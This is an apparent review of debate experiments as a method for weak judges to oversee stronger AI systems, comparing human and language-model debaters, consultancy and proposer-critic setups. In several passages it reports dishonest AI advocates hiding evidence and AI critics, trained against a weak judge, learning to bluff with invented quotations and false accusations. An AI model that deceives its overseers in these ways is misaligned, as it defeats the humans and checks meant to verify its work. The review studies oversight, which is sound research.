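Fetler's *The Cool War* (1963) is about two rival spies, the Russian Pashkov and the American Colonel James, who each end up with a face surgically altered to resemble the other's. In Stockholm, Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents, and the debaters disagreed about why. The correct answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

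The honest debater started badly. After complaining that the story was confusing, they quoted a report that the Cubans had been arrested with a cache of arms and were blaming "a fat little Russian" for framing them. They didn't explain who this Russian was or why the quotation mentioned an ambulance. The dishonest debater had a line that seemed to settle the matter, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 30%, partly because they wrongly believed that the honest side's evidence had not mentioned arms.

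In the second round, the honest debater pointed out the judge's mistake, quoted Pashkov calling himself short and fat, and explained that Pashkov had used the ambulance to switch places with the colonel. The judge apologised, moved to 60% and asked how the framing had worked. In the third round, the honest debater answered that the friendly conversation came before the betrayal, and quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car.

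The dishonest debater spent the same turn quoting the arms sale, because the judge had asked twice to see more of it. The quotation included the first half of the frame-up, in which Pashkov slips that invoice into a pocket. The judge ended at 99%, noting that the honest side's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater had not contested it.

After one round, this judge was at 30%, the same level at which the judge of *The Avenger* had stopped. Stopping then would have produced another wrong verdict, and coders could have found many faults in the honest debater's opening. Because the judge continued, the debate counts as a success and nobody tagged its mistakes.

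The recovery required the judge to keep going and admit an error, and the honest debater to explain the evidence in an order that someone who hadn't read the story could follow. It also depended on the opponent not arguing that Pashkov wanted both to annoy the Americans and to have someone to blame. GPT-4 made roughly this argument for the wrong answer in a parallel debate between AI debaters. The judge of that debate started at 60% and ended at only 65%, although the honest AI debater's weak case was probably part of the reason.

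### The same question with no opponent

In a consultancy on this question, a human consultant defended the wrong answer before a different judge. Much of the consultant's opening matches the dishonest debater's almost word for word, so the same person probably wrote both. This makes the comparison unusually close, but the researchers printed it because the debate succeeded and the consultancy failed.

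The consultancy lasted eleven speeches, and the judge stayed at or near 50% for most of it. After the fourth speech, the judge asked what evidence someone defending the other answer would use. The consultant quoted part of the report about the arrested Cubans but left out their claim that a Russian had framed them, and described them as Pashkov's captured partners. The question was a good one, but the partial answer moved the judge the wrong way, to 30%.

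The judge returned to 50% in the next round and then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, neither of which had anything to do with the arms sale. The consultant had already quoted the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice, but the judge never learned that the invoice later turned up in a stolen car. The judge gave a final probability of 40% and noted that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

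No honest debater took part here, so none could have caused the error. Most of it came from the consultant's selective answers. The judge could have asked what had happened to the invoice or how the Cubans had explained their arrest, but that is hard to expect of someone who hasn't read the story. In the debate, the honest debater's single quotation about the stolen car gave the other judge what eleven speeches had not. Even so, the consultancy judge's 40% was a smaller error than the 10% and 1% that ended two of the debates.

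### Evidence saved for a round that may not come

Because the judge could stop after any round, an honest or dishonest debater who saved evidence for the next turn might never get to use it. This happened in another of the randomly drawn debates, about the story *The Five Hells of Orion*. The dishonest debater ran out of quotation space and promised more in the next round, but the judge ended the debate with 99% on the correct answer.

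Each turn had its own quotation allowance, and debaters could not save unused characters for later, so the honest debater in *The Avenger* gained nothing by leaving about 120 unused. Debaters still had to choose which passages to quote first, and a sensible rule is to start with the passage that would settle the question on its own.

The honest debater in *The Cool War* broke this rule without consequence. The passage about the stolen car was their best evidence, but they didn't quote it until the third round. At about 90 characters, it would have fitted into the opening statement if the debater had cut Pashkov's question about the ambulance, which only confused the judge.

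Debaters have to fit quotations and explanations into the same limited space. In the debate about Evelyn, the honest debater opened with a strong quotation but left the judge to work out what it proved. In the last round of the Jupiter debate, the honest debater offered explanations with no quotations to support them. Michael and colleagues tried different length limits and found that debaters did not always use the extra space when limits were longer, and that shorter limits sometimes made it hard to fit in a complete argument.

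Repetition also wastes space. Only 3% of the text that human debaters quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 35% in GPT-4's debates. When GPT-4 defended the correct answer about Pashkov, it quoted the other side's best evidence, the line about causing a disturbance near the United States, in each of its first five speeches.

Judges also influence how debaters use their space. In *The Cool War*, the judge asked for more of the arms sale, which used up the dishonest debater's quotation allowance and revealed a damaging detail. But a poor request can make an honest debater waste a turn on something irrelevant.

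Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always have reason to argue as though the opponent might get another turn, because this discourages claims that the opponent could refute. An honest debater should make claims with another round in mind, but it is safer to present the evidence as though there won't be one.

### Overrating one's own case

In pilot experiments in autumn 2022, Michael and colleagues tried a format in which the judge said nothing and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. These debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated the strength of their own argument. The researchers suggest that this may be an example of the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. They give no figures, so the size of the problem is unknown.

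The explanation is plausible because an honest debater has read the whole story and can see that the answer is right, so a quotation that merely fits the answer may look like proof to them. Requiring both sides to agree to end the debate offers little protection against this, because a dishonest debater who believes the judge is leaning their way will agree.

The silent format caused other problems. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had dealt with a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it repeatedly. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. The researchers therefore let the judge comment between rounds and showed debaters the judge's probabilities.

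This change helped the honest debater in *The Cool War* recover. When the judge first gave 30%, the debater asked whether the judge was serious. The quotation about the framed Cubans was explicit to someone who knew the plot, and the debater learned from the judge's questions what an outsider was missing.

High confidence is sometimes justified. In a randomly drawn debate about an asteroid, the honest debater found a line that stated the correct answer almost verbatim and declared in the opening statement that the debate was over. The judge gave the correct answer 85% after that round and 99% two rounds later. The honest debater in *The Avenger* may have felt just as sure about the tear on Robert's cheek, but did not learn that the judge was unconvinced until the debate had ended.

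## Experiments that change how skilled the debaters are

Rereading a lost debate can show what a better honest debater might have said. An experimenter can instead bring in better debaters and see whether judges decide correctly more often. The difficulty is that new debaters usually improve both sides at once. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why this matters:

log-odds of a correct verdict = truth advantage + honest skill − dishonest skill

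The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct verdict divided by the chance of a wrong one. Judges of the human debates in 2023 were right 84% of the time, which gives odds of 5.25 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.66. One more unit of honest skill would raise accuracy to about 93%, and one more unit of dishonest skill would lower it to about 66%. One more unit of each would leave it at 84%. Equal improvement by both debaters therefore raises accuracy only if it also increases the truth advantage, which is how much easier the correct answer is to defend when both debaters are equally skilled. If the extra unit of skill on each side also added 0.3 to the truth advantage, accuracy would rise to about 88%.

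In this model, the judge's accuracy can stay flat as both debaters improve, even if the honest debater's mistakes cause most wrong verdicts. A better honest debater might have won nearly all of the lost debates, but opponents who improve just as much will win about as many debates that they would previously have lost. Improving both sides therefore tests whether debate becomes more reliable with more skilled debaters. To measure how many wrong verdicts the honest debater's mistakes cause, an experiment would have to improve the honest debater alone.

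### Human debaters compared with GPT-4

Michael and colleagues had human judges decide debates between two people and debates between two copies of GPT-4. Judges were 84% accurate with human debaters and 78% accurate with GPT-4. In consultancy, they were 74% accurate with human consultants and 80% accurate with GPT-4. The researchers read this as evidence that more skilled experts make debate better and consultancy worse.

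| Measure | Human debates | GPT-4 debates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of debates | 154 | 87 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 78% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| New quoted characters per round, out of 500 | 362 | 127 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotes | 3% | 35% |
| Judges' rating of how well debaters answered each other (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Judges' rating of the evidence (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 2.2 |
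| Judges' average score | −0.89 | −1.20 |

GPT-4 was the weaker debater. It used only a quarter of its quotation allowance on passages the judge had not yet seen, and judges complained that they could hardly get new quotes from it. The judges' scores also dropped more than their accuracy did. A judge who declared 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, better than the average for judges of GPT-4's debates.

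GPT-4 quoted little and failed to answer its opponent, whether it was defending the right answer or the wrong one. These faults count as honest debater mistakes only when it was defending the right answer. On the wrong side, they made GPT-4 easier to beat. The comparison of 84% with 78% mixes these two effects.

Consultancy makes it easier to see how well an advocate argues each side, because only one advocate speaks. Judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was dishonest when it lied badly, but could never be sure it was honest when they caught no lie. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges' overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, which implies that they were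 right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest, if honest and dishonest assignments were about equally common.

In the units of the illustrative model, replacing GPT-4 with people therefore added about 0.9 to honest skill and about 1.5 to dishonest skill. Accuracy in debate rose from 78% to 84%, but it would have fallen to about 66% if those gains had carried over unchanged. The most likely reason they didn't is that much of a dishonest consultant's skill lies in hiding evidence, which doesn't work against an opponent who has read the same story.

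These results come from small samples. A rough 95% interval for the six-point difference in debate accuracy runs from about −4 to 16 points. Chance alone would produce a reversal between debate and consultancy at least this large about 15% of the time. The conditions also differed in more than debater skill. Human debates began in February 2023, but GPT-4 joined the platform only in July, when many judges already had months of practice and feedback. This may have made GPT-4's results look better. On the other hand, the researchers did not work hard on its prompts, and its training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar.

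### Rating each debater on both sides

Khan and colleagues could vary skill more finely because all their debaters were language models. They started with four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) and strengthened them in two ways without further training. In best-of-*N*, the debater wrote *N* versions of an argument and a second model, GPT-4-Turbo, picked the most persuasive. This second model had not read the story, and it judged each version against a dummy opponent that only asserted that its own answer was better. In critique-and-refinement, another model criticised the draft and the debater revised it.

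This produced 20 debaters of varying strength, which met in 40 pairings over 291 questions. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Every debater received one rating for arguing the correct answer (*E*<sub>C</sub>) and another for arguing the wrong one (*E*<sub>I</sub>), chosen to fit this formula as closely as possible:

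chance that the honest debater wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>I</sub> − *E*<sub>C</sub>)/400))

*E*<sub>C</sub> is the honest debater's Elo rating and *E*<sub>I</sub> is its opponent's. The formula is the illustrative model on a different scale, where one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. When a model debates a copy of itself, the difference between its two ratings is its truth advantage.

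Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. The researchers then had each debater face a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judge accuracy again rose with the debater's rating. When GPT-4-Turbo picked the best of 16 arguments on each side, AI judges reached 76% accuracy, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points.

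The ratings also allow a rough estimate of what happens when only one side is strong. Averaged over three AI judges, the ratings with best-of-16 were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo and −60 for GPT-3.5. If both models have a truth advantage of 200 points, the correct answer should win about 91% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo argues for it against GPT-3.5, but only about half the time when they swap sides. The real figure for a weak honest debater is probably below half, because the truth advantage was smaller for weaker debaters. The estimate assumes that the effects of the two debaters' skill simply add up, but it suggests that an honest debater's lack of skill can cancel out the whole benefit of being right.

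### What the more persuasive debaters did better

The stronger debaters quoted more, used longer quotations that the software could verify, invented fewer quotations, and repeated themselves less. The best prompts told debaters to list possible quotations before writing, to criticise the opponent's case in the second round, and to defend their own in the third. Without this advice, debaters tended to restate their arguments. In these experiments, becoming more persuasive largely meant avoiding the mistakes that make honest debaters lose.

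Skill at finding quotations probably favours the honest side more than general persuasiveness does. A story usually contains better quotations for the correct answer, so a debater who searches it more thoroughly gains more when arguing for that answer. A debater who became more persuasive by sounding confident might gain equally on either side.

When Khan and colleagues applied the same methods to consultants, who argue without an opponent, those defending the wrong answer gained more than those defending the correct one, and judge accuracy fell. The researchers attribute this to the models being poor liars at first, which leaves more room to improve at deception. Dishonest debaters had similar room to improve, since their 16 candidate arguments varied more in persuasiveness than the honest debaters' did, but in debate the honest side gained more. Some of what makes a dishonest consultant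 more persuasive seems to be of little use against an equally improved opponent.

Several features of the experiment may have exaggerated the advantage of honesty. Dishonest models sometimes conceded the debate even when instructed not to, and a concession reveals the correct answer to the judge however badly the honest debater has argued. The researchers reduced concessions by choosing prompts that raised a debater's rating over prompts that raised accuracy, but critique-and-refinement made concessions more common again. Also, GPT-4-Turbo both picked the arguments and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base picked the arguments instead, the link between skill and accuracy was weaker. However, accuracy rose with skill under all three AI judges, so the trend did not depend on using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

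The evidence from human judges is more limited. Khan and colleagues showed them debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 with best-of-16, and collected 519 judgments across debate and consultancy. Accuracy in these debates was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, where it ranged from 86% to 92%. But the two weaker models gave very similar results, although AI judges had rated them 139 points apart. Human accuracy also didn't clearly rise across the GPT-4 experiments, which began with no selection of arguments and ended with best-of-16, where accuracy was 88%. The questions, prompts and length limits changed between these experiments, which could have hidden a modest gain. People and AI judges evidently differ in what persuades them, and a debater tuned to persuade an AI judge may not do much better with a human one.

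### Skill on a wider range of tasks

All those debates were about stories. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the rating exercise on nine tasks. Three had a text that the judge could not see. Five had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the last combined text with images. Without a hidden text, the judge is at a disadvantage only if the debaters reason better or know more.

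The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. The researchers sampled 512 pairings, had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge them, and gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the correct side and the wrong side, as Khan and colleagues had done.

All five were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill on the tasks with a hidden text, but showed no clear trend on the text-only tasks without one. Stronger debaters also led to more correct verdicts when the judge depended on them for information, but made little difference when the judge could use its own knowledge. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy, which is what the illustrative model predicts when both sides improve equally.

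These debates consisted only of opening arguments, so neither side could reply to the other. If the truth advantage comes mainly from refuting lies, this design would miss most of it. However, cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy in the study's main experiments, which weakens this objection. The models may have been too poor at refutation for the extra rounds to help. The experiment also had only five debaters, so it could have missed a moderate trend.

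The two 2024 studies suggest that more skilled debaters help the honest side when the skill is finding evidence. They give much less reason to expect this in mathematics or logic, where the honest debater has to explain an error to a judge who may not follow the explanation. Current models are also far more capable than the ones these studies used, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.5, so the trend may not continue among stronger debaters.

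### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers assigned the sides, so a model that would have answered correctly might have to defend the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that arguing against their own beliefs made models less persuasive to an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on moral and opinion questions.

The size of this handicap did not depend on a model's overall strength. When the models took turns, it was small for GPT-o3, the strongest model, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but large for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as GPT-o3 when both argued for what they believed, but it fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing for the side it did not believe.

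If the same holds for factual questions, assigned debates make dishonest debaters look less skilled than they are. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the debating model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text and 84% of text-only questions without one, so the honest debater was usually arguing for what it believed and the dishonest debater against it. Part of the measured advantage for truth may come from models arguing less well against their beliefs, and that part would shrink if training taught a model to argue equally well for either side.

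On the remaining questions, the honest debater is the one handicapped, because it has to argue for a correct answer that the model rejects. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on these questions. Some of the difference must come from the questions being harder, but the honest debater is also more likely to miss evidence for an answer that the model rejects.

There are two reasons for caution about the belief effect. When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. More simply, the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of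 the time on average, whoever was arguing for it. If the debaters and the judge had learned similar moral views, each debater would do better defending its own view even if belief didn't affect how well it argued.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Research on ordinary conversation also raises doubt about whether the truth advantage will keep growing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. The models argued for falsehoods as successfully as for truths when people were unsure of their answer, and less successfully only when people were already confident of the truth. In an experiment that also included human persuaders, the models were more persuasive than the humans overall but had a smaller truth advantage. The researchers therefore suggest that the advantage may shrink as AI systems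 become more persuasive.

That prediction is the reverse of what Khan and colleagues found in debates, but the two results are compatible. Conversation with a single persuader resembles consultancy, where improving the consultant also favoured the wrong answer. Judges in debate experiments often start near 50% confidence, where truth had no advantage in the conversations. If this carries over to debate, most of the truth advantage there must come from the competent opponent and trustworthy quotations that the protocol adds, and these help little if the honest debater uses them badly.

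### Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides

In their October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues showed non-experts debates in which both sides were argued by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger debater than any in the 2024 studies. The debates covered 100 questions about science and technology, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028).

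Those percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, so 39 people still chose the wrong answer after reading the debate. The 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%. A strong honest advocate did not prevent most of the errors that people had been inclined to make. In a pool that combined these participants with others who later discussed the debates in groups, a quarter of the answers given with at least 85% confidence were wrong.

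The 57.6% accuracy is not directly comparable with the 84% of 2023, because the new judges started from a worse position and had less to work with. The researchers had deliberately recruited about half of them from people with a false belief about the general topic. In log-odds, the debate moved accuracy by about 0.66 units, compared with about 1.66 from an even start in 2023. The 2023 judges were also practised, could question the debaters and could rely on verified quotations from a story. In the new experiment, participants read a finished transcript and had no source for checking factual claims. If a debater cited a test flight that never took place, only the opponent could object, and the participant had to decide whom to believe.

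The dishonest debater may also have been harder to beat than its predecessors. The researchers worried that a model trained to be truthful would drift towards the correct answer while appearing to defend the wrong one, so they told both debaters to stay consistent about the general topic. For example, a debater defending a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as though such aircraft had never existed. This should have made disguised concessions rarer, but it also committed the dishonest debater to a broader falsehood that the honest one could attack.

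Carro and colleagues did not code the causes of the 39 wrong answers. The honest debater may have left out a decisive fact, as weaker models often did, or it may have given a good explanation that the reader didn't accept. Confidence-weighted voting among several participants reached 65.3% accuracy, which suggests that some errors were specific to individual judges. But the voting groups were also more accurate than individuals before the debate, at 45.8%, so the debate improved their accuracy only slightly more. The researchers have released their data, and coding the transcripts would help test whether current honest debaters still make the mistakes that coders found in 2023 and 2024.

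### The same arguments before different judges

The researchers also gave the Opus debates to AI judges, which separates the debaters' skill from the judge's more cleanly than any comparison above. The transcripts came from one fixed set, so the honest arguments were equally good for every judge. Without any instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

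Gemma answered many questions correctly before reading the debate, but it gave up a large share of those answers even though Claude Opus 4.5 was arguing for them. Differences in the honest debater's skill can't explain why Gemma did so much worse than GPT-5.2. An even clearer honest argument might have kept Gemma from abandoning some correct answers, but persuading such a weak judge takes more than ordinary competence. The starting accuracies also show that these models already knew many of the answers, so GPT-5.2 needed the honest debater's help less than a person would.

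Khan and colleagues had earlier seen a milder version of this when they gave identical debates to three AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge for every debater, and it separated strong debaters from weak ones by a wider margin than the others did. When debates ran for up to six rounds, its accuracy held steady, while GPT-3.5's fell significantly after the second. The researchers think that better quotations from the honest side would prevent some of this decline, but an honest debater gains little from finding a good quotation if the judge cannot tell it from a poor one.

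## Tests in which the honest side must find the error itself

In most experiments so far, researchers assigned the sides, so the honest debater had to show the judge why the opposing answer was wrong but did not have to notice that it was wrong. When the honest debater left out the decisive evidence, a reader of the transcript could not tell whether it had missed the problem with the opponent's answer or had seen it and argued badly. In practice, an AI system that checks another system's work has no assigned side, so it has to find an error before it can argue about one.

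Researchers can separate these two failures using programming and logic problems, because a computer can check each solution and a critic can decide whether to object. If the critic approves a faulty program, it has missed the flaw. If it objects and the judge approves the program anyway, the critic has found the flaw but failed to convince the judge. The split is imperfect, since a critic can object to a faulty program for the wrong reason.

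### A critic that is free to agree

In the proposer-critic experiment that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026, the critic isn't told whether the proposer's solution is correct and must find any error itself. *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics in June. The proposer and the critic are copies of one strong model. After the proposer writes a solution, the critic states its position with reasons, and the two exchange rebuttals. A weaker model from the same family, which can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is correct. Under the instructions, both debaters can win if the critic accepts a correct solution. In an earlier version, the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues in 2024, the proposer also chose its own answer, but its opponent had to disagree.

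A wrong verdict here means approving a faulty solution or rejecting a correct one. The honest side is the proposer when the solution is correct, and the critic when the solution is faulty and the critic objects to it.

The code problems come from programming contests, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic problems come from ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and then produce an exact output grid. For comparison, the researchers also had the judge evaluate the solution alone, with only the critic's opening statement, and in a consultancy. The consultant defended its own solution rather than an assigned one, so this consultancy was milder than in the earlier experiments.

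The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of one score for correct solutions and one for faulty solutions. Each score combines how many solutions of that kind the judge recognised with how often the judge was right when it labelled a solution as that kind. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

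| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate | Debate minus consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
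| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate scored 14 to 16 points higher than consultancy on three pairings and showed no measurable gain on the other two. The gains came mainly from the judge catching more faulty solutions. With Gemini, for example, the judge approved a faulty solution in 18.3% of all consultancies and 8.3% of all debates.

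Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 New York University study, worried in a comment that macro-F1 might overstate debate's benefit. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, and macro-F1 is lower for a judge who favours one verdict, even if that judge is no worse informed. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. So debate helped, though by less than the macro-F1 figures suggest. The gain also depends on the judge's instructions. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen pair's judge a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the macro-F1 gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

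Michael also objected that this is "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that their format is collaborative. A proposer with a faulty solution usually believes in it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well debaters argue dishonestly. It is better suited to measuring how often the honest side fails when nobody is trying to deceive the judge.

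### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on authority.

The critic's advantage was measured against a judge who saw only the solution. The critic was clearly ahead on the three pairings that gained, slightly behind on gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points ahead on the smaller Qwen pair. All the debating models, including the two that brought no gain, were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone isn't enough to produce a gain.

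The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts for signs that the judge had checked claims itself. On the pairings that gained, judges had done so in 91% to 100% of correct verdicts in full debates. The rate was lower in debate than in consultancy on gpt-oss (31%, down from 82%) and on the smaller Qwen pair (53%, down from 67%). No human checked a sample of these labels, but a few mislabelled transcripts could not explain a drop as large as the one on gpt-oss.

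In one contest problem, the program had to build a tree that had a given number of nodes and whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes must have a total of at least 2*n* − 1, while the program accepted any total from *n* upwards. Working through that argument prompted the judge to try a three-node case that neither debater had run, and it correctly rejected the program.

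Both conditions held on three pairings and both failed on two, so these results can't show whether either is enough alone. The June results suggest that the critic's advantage matters more. On the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion much of the time, despite instructions to verify everything. Some of the drop in recall must come from harder questions, because critics tend to make mistakes on problems that the judge would also get wrong.

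On mathematics, debate beat consultancy for two of the three pairings, including gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. But the critic didn't help gpt-oss, which scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's explanations made the judge worse, lowering the score to 0.682. The critic did help the larger Qwen pair, which scored 0.690 with debate, 0.641 with the solution alone and 0.535 with consultancy.

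### Flaws missed and flaws not believed

An invented example shows how to divide wrong verdicts by cause. Suppose a proposer writes 100 solutions, 40 of them faulty. The critic objects to 28 of the faulty ones and misses the other 12. The judge approves 11 of the 12 that the critic missed and 7 of the 28 that it objected to. The judge has then approved 18 faulty solutions, 11 (61%) because nobody found the flaw and 7 (39%) because the judge did not believe the critic.

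If the critic found every flaw but the judge still disbelieved a quarter of the objections, the judge would approve 10 of the 40 faulty solutions. This would prevent eight errors, fewer than the 11 caused by missed flaws, because the judge would disbelieve some of the new objections. With the original critic, a judge who believed every objection would prevent seven errors. But suppose the critic also objects to 6 of the 60 correct solutions, and the original judge believes two of those objections. The more trusting judge would believe all six and reject four more correct solutions, reducing the net improvement to three verdicts.

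The published counts from the May experiment imply that critics approved 22% of faulty solutions with the Gemini pair, 27% with the larger Qwen pair, 37% with the smaller Qwen pair, 51% with Opus and 53% with gpt-oss. These rates don't show how many of the judges' wrong verdicts followed a critic's mistake, because a judge can catch a flaw that the critic missed.

Changing the judge gives better evidence. Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B, instead of the 35B model, judge the code debates it had argued. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate. If the smaller judge had been dismissing many sound objections, a stronger judge should have accepted some of them and scored higher. Most of the remaining errors in these debates therefore probably involved flaws that the critic had missed. This isn't conclusive, since the new judge was the same model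 as the critic and may have had the same blind spots.

Whether a missed flaw is an honest mistake depends on whether the critic could have found it. The researchers examined faulty solutions that critics had approved. In 85% to 100% of cases, the critic had accepted the proposer's approach and checked the solution against it instead of returning to the problem. On a grid puzzle, this means the critic adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the output followed it. The critic had the example grids and could have worked out its own rule first, so some of these failures look avoidable. Others may have been beyond the model's ability, and some flaws may be beyond any competent critic.

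In one case from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic found the flaw but the judge did not believe it. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct answer was 1. In its last speech, the critic said that the program failed on zero, but misreported the output as 0. The judge claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The critic could have quoted the output correctly and raised the case sooner. But the program was only a few lines long, and a judge who had read them would have seen that it had no such rule.

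Sometimes the judge makes an error that neither debater caused. In another code debate, the proposer and critic both rightly considered a program correct. The judge rejected it for a supposed indexing bug, although the line above the one it quoted prevented that bug. The objection first came up in the verdict, so the proposer could hardly have answered it.

In their 2026 training experiments on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues separated finding flaws from conveying them in a different way. They froze the model that wrote the solutions and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a weaker judge of the true verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, and the researchers don't know whether the critic explained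 badly or the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from. Still, at least part of the critic's difficulty was persuading the judge, whereas the limit in the Qwen code debates seems to have been finding the errors.

### Verdicts without rebuttals

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy in the May experiment. On the three pairings that gained from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. On the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the judge's verdicts became no more accurate overall.

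This counts against weak rebuttal as a main cause of error in this setting. Cutting the exchange after the critic's opening would have corrected many verdicts if honest sides had often been ahead at that point and then lost, but most errors were already present after the opening. The comparison is only between the rebuttals these models wrote and no rebuttals at all, so much better rebuttals might still have changed the judge's verdicts.

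*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, another proposer-critic experiment, had broadly similar results. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic raised accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

The result may not carry over to debates about hidden texts. On a code problem, the judge already has everything needed to test an objection, but in a debate about a story, each reply can bring in a passage the judge has never seen. The honest debater in *The Cool War* recovered from 30% this way.

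Rebuttals may also matter more when the judge can do little checking of its own. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their training experiments by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Critics trained against this judge learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. Giving the proposer a rebuttal then kept the judge more accurate and led to better solutions. With the ordinary judge, the rebuttal did not help. The proposer used capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had them.

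Elasky and colleagues' smallest judge got no such benefit, so a judge's weakness alone doesn't make rebuttals useful. Their models also hadn't been trained to win debates, and the researchers limit their conclusion to verdicts from models used as they are.

### Debates in which both sides are wrong

Debate did much worse in an earlier study by two of the same researchers. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge, on coding problems and ARC-AGI puzzles. Some debates had a proposer and a critic. In others, two proposers each defended their own solution, and the judge could approve both, one or neither. Across 16 conditions, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and won in one. Showing the judge only the solutions, with no arguments, did at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

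The worst results came from coding debates in which both GPT-5-mini proposers had written faulty solutions. The judge was correct about 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing two separate consultants. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right.

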